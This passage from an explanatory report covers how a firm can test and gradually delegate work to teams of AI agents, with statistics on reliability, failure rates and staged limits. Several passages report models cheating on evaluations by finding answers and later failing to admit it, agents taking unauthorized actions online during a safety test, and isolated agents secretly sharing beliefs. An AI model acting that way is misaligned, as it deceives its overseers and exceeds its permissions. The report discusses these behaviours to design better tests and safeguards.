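Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can combine evidence about related events. If five shipments each have a 10% chance of arriving late, an agent that treats them as independent will estimate a one-in-100,000 chance that all five are late. But if they all travel on the same ship, the chance is close to 10%. A firm could build questions like this from its own delivery records. A team of agents that gets them wrong may also give too much weight to five reports that share a source.

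Agents with access to the internet or the firm's current files might find the outcome instead of working it out. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at security exercises. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched for published solutions, and others had read answers from the testing system.

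A strict warning reduced the share of attempts that involved cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it made four models cheat more. The dishwasher maker should therefore remove the outcome from the files, block access to it, and also tell the agents the rules.

The evaluation also shouldn't rely on asking the agents afterward whether they cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what was allowed. Someone needs to read the action logs for a sample of successes as well as for failures.

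### Averages, consistency and kinds of failure

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated attempts. For example, two teams could each succeed 80% of the time, one by having an 80% chance on every job and the other by always succeeding on four fifths of the jobs and always failing on the rest.

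If each team attempts a randomly chosen job five times, the first has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of succeeding every time, and the second has an 80% chance. The second team is easier to manage if the firm can recognize the jobs that team fails on, because a person can do those. But a vote over repeated attempts would help only the first team.

A firm can measure consistency without running every job hundreds of times. If eight of ten attempts at a job succeed, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts contain only successes. The estimated chance of three successes in a row is therefore 56/120, or 47%. The firm can average this figure over all its jobs and report it next to the ordinary success rate.

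The evaluation should also report how often failed attempts give the same wrong answer. Ten attempts that all wrongly put the repair market at €84 million have a different problem from ten that each give a different wrong figure.

Sorting failures by cause shows what to fix. Kim, Gu and colleagues used a classification by Cemri and colleagues, which sorts 14 ways that groups of agents fail under three headings: poor specification of the work, agents working at cross-purposes, and poor checking. People who applied the classification reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. For example, if they agree on 90% of cases when chance alone would give 40%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.83.

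Classifying agents' errors can reveal differences that don't show up in their success rates. Teams with a central coordinator succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%. But the coordinated teams left out information they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Teams with the mixed arrangement made more arithmetic errors than the baseline, apparently because rounding errors passed from one agent to the next.

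In the dishwasher case, a log entry that reads "wrong market size" might lead the firm to buy a better model. A fuller entry would record that the researcher misread a table, the shared document omitted the doubt about the figure, and the reviewer only compared copies of the figure with each other. Replacing the model would not fix the last two faults, which would still matter if the new model sometimes misread a table. To make such records reliable, two people should classify some of the same failures separately and compare their answers.

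### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the organization completes 300 test jobs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%

The firm can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

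But runs are often related. The firm might run each of 30 projects ten times, and an awkward table in one project could mislead the agents in most of its ten runs. The formula for the effective number of agents also works for runs. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 300 runs count as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 54.5 independent ones. Dividing 3 by 54.5 gives an upper limit of about 5.5%.

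| Correlation within groups of ten | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The 5.5% figure is approximate, but a simple example shows that it is realistic. Suppose that a tenth of all projects contain a trap, and that the agents fall for it in half of their runs. The overall failure rate is then 5%, and the correlation is close to 0.5. The chance that a test of 30 projects includes no traps is 0.9^30, or 4%. Other patterns with the same correlation give lower limits, one of them about 2%, but a firm that has seen no failures can't tell which pattern it has.

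The firm can fix this by testing more projects instead of repeating the same ones. With ten runs per project and a correlation of 0.5 between them, it would need 1,650 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1%. It would need only 300 if each came from a different project and the runs were otherwise independent. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, so the firm could run most projects once and a few of them ten times.

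Putting agents in separate projects may not isolate them if they share memory or can reach one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been in contact and shared a mistaken belief about how a program would score them.

One failure in 300 independent runs gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the failure rate. If the firm then changes the instructions to fix the cause, it is testing a different organization and has to start a new count.

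Even a 1% limit on the failure rate may be too high. An organization that makes 50 important decisions a year and fails on 1% of them has a 39% chance of at least one failure that year. The firm can accept that risk if a failure costs €2,000, but if it costs €1 million, a person should still check every decision.

### What the tests can miss

The calculation assumes that the agents will behave at work as they did in the test, but they may not if they can tell the difference. Noticing a test doesn't always make an agent look better. According to Forkast, when a model in one of Apollo Research's tests tried to work out what the testers were measuring, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time. A strategy based on a wrong guess could distort the result in ways nobody intended. A firm can reduce the problem by testing agents on real past jobs, with the original file names and messy emails,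 and then checking whether random audits of live work find a similar failure rate.

Rare events are a more basic limit. If a supplier sends two contradictory price lists once in every 2,000 jobs, a random sample of 300 jobs has only a 14% chance of including such a case. The firm can write some rare cases itself from old complaints and near misses. It should report the results on these separately, because a set of unusually hard jobs doesn't measure the normal failure rate.

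Replacing a model can also make old test results useless. The AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% to 14.1% for four of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's explanation that cheating depends strongly on training techniques as well as raw capability. A more capable replacement could therefore be less honest, so a firm shouldn't assume that the old model's results apply to it.

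The dishwasher maker could set aside 50 varied jobs, retest the agents on them after every change of model, and stop the agents if they fail three or more. If the failure rate is still 1%, this rule would stop the agents by mistake in about 1.4% of retests. If the rate has risen to 10%, it would stop them in about 89% of retests. The agents must never see the answers, or the retest will gradually come to measure their memory.

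The firm can learn little from a one-day test about agents that have been condensing their memories for three months. Instead of waiting three months, it could copy the memory files of agents that have already worked that long and start some tests from those copies. This wouldn't reproduce every effect of a long run, but it could show whether old summaries contain false claims or have lost a limit such as the warranty rule.

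The tests also need limits. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports that agents took unauthorized actions online during a UK safety evaluation. A test copy of the office should have no working payment details and no way to send email outside the firm.

### Delegating in stages

No affordable test will rule out every serious failure, so the firm should increase the agents' authority gradually and limit how much they can lose at each stage. The figures below are examples for a firm the size of the dishwasher maker.

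| Stage | Evidence required to begin | Limit on damage | Trigger for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on copies of past and current jobs | A closed test system that staff have tried to get out of | Nobody uses the results, and the agents can't reach customers or make payments | An agent acts outside the test system |
| Drafts for people to use | Better results than one agent on the same budget, and few planted errors in status reports | A person opens the source of every important claim | More serious errors than in the tests, or a false claim that returns after a correction |
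| Small, reversible actions | No serious failure in 300 jobs from different projects | €200 per action and €5,000 for all actions that nobody has yet checked | Three failures in the 50-job retest, or two failures with the same cause |
| Wider authority over the same kind of work | Six months of audited results, including at least one change of model | A person approves anything that costs over €20,000 or is hard to undo | A change of model or instructions, until the organization passes the tests again |

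The total limit in the third stage matters more than the limit per action. If all the agents share a mistaken refund rule, they could approve 500 refunds of €100 before anyone notices. Each refund is well below the €200 limit per action, but together they cost €50,000. The total limit would make the agents stop after 50 refunds and wait for someone to review them.

The firm must also be able to stop the agents. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for an organization in which a single firm controls every agent. Once the dishwasher maker's agents negotiate with a supplier's agents, the dishwasher maker can switch off only its own. It should treat such negotiations as a new stage, with new tests, even if its agents have done well inside the firm.

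A trigger should send the work back to an earlier stage, and people need enough time to do it. If the firm has dismissed everyone who knows how to handle refunds, its manager will be tempted to explain the failures away. The cost of delegation includes keeping some of that staff time available.

Delay also has a cost. Suppose that letting the agents act on their own would save €8,000 a month, and that the tests take three months and cost €6,000 to run. Testing first then costs €30,000. If the tests lower the chance of a €1 million loss from 5% to 1%, they prevent an expected loss of €40,000 and are worth doing. If the worst likely loss is €50,000, the same reduction prevents an expected loss of only €2,000, and the firm would do better to start sooner.

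Limits on damage make much of this waiting unnecessary. With a firm limit of €5,000 a month on losses, the agents would still save more than they lost in their worst month, and would produce evidence about real work. This argument holds only if losses are noticed quickly. A wrongly classified expense or an unfairly rejected applicant may not count toward any limit for a year.

A long test program can also become outdated before it ends. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by mid-November, and the second replacement more than doubled the score on the Remote Labor Index. A firm that needs three months to approve a model may always be using an old one. It should automate what it can of the tests so that it can repeat those parts within days. It should also let agents take on bookkeeping before decisions about strategy.

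The hardest step for a laboratory that uses agents to study AI safety is letting them assemble the safety assessment themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people in that later stage to a body that evaluates the results of research it has funded. Delay could do harm here too, especially if other developers keep building more powerful systems. But a cap on losses would not work for a dangerous AI, so the evidence required for this step should include a good record of judging the results of finished projects.
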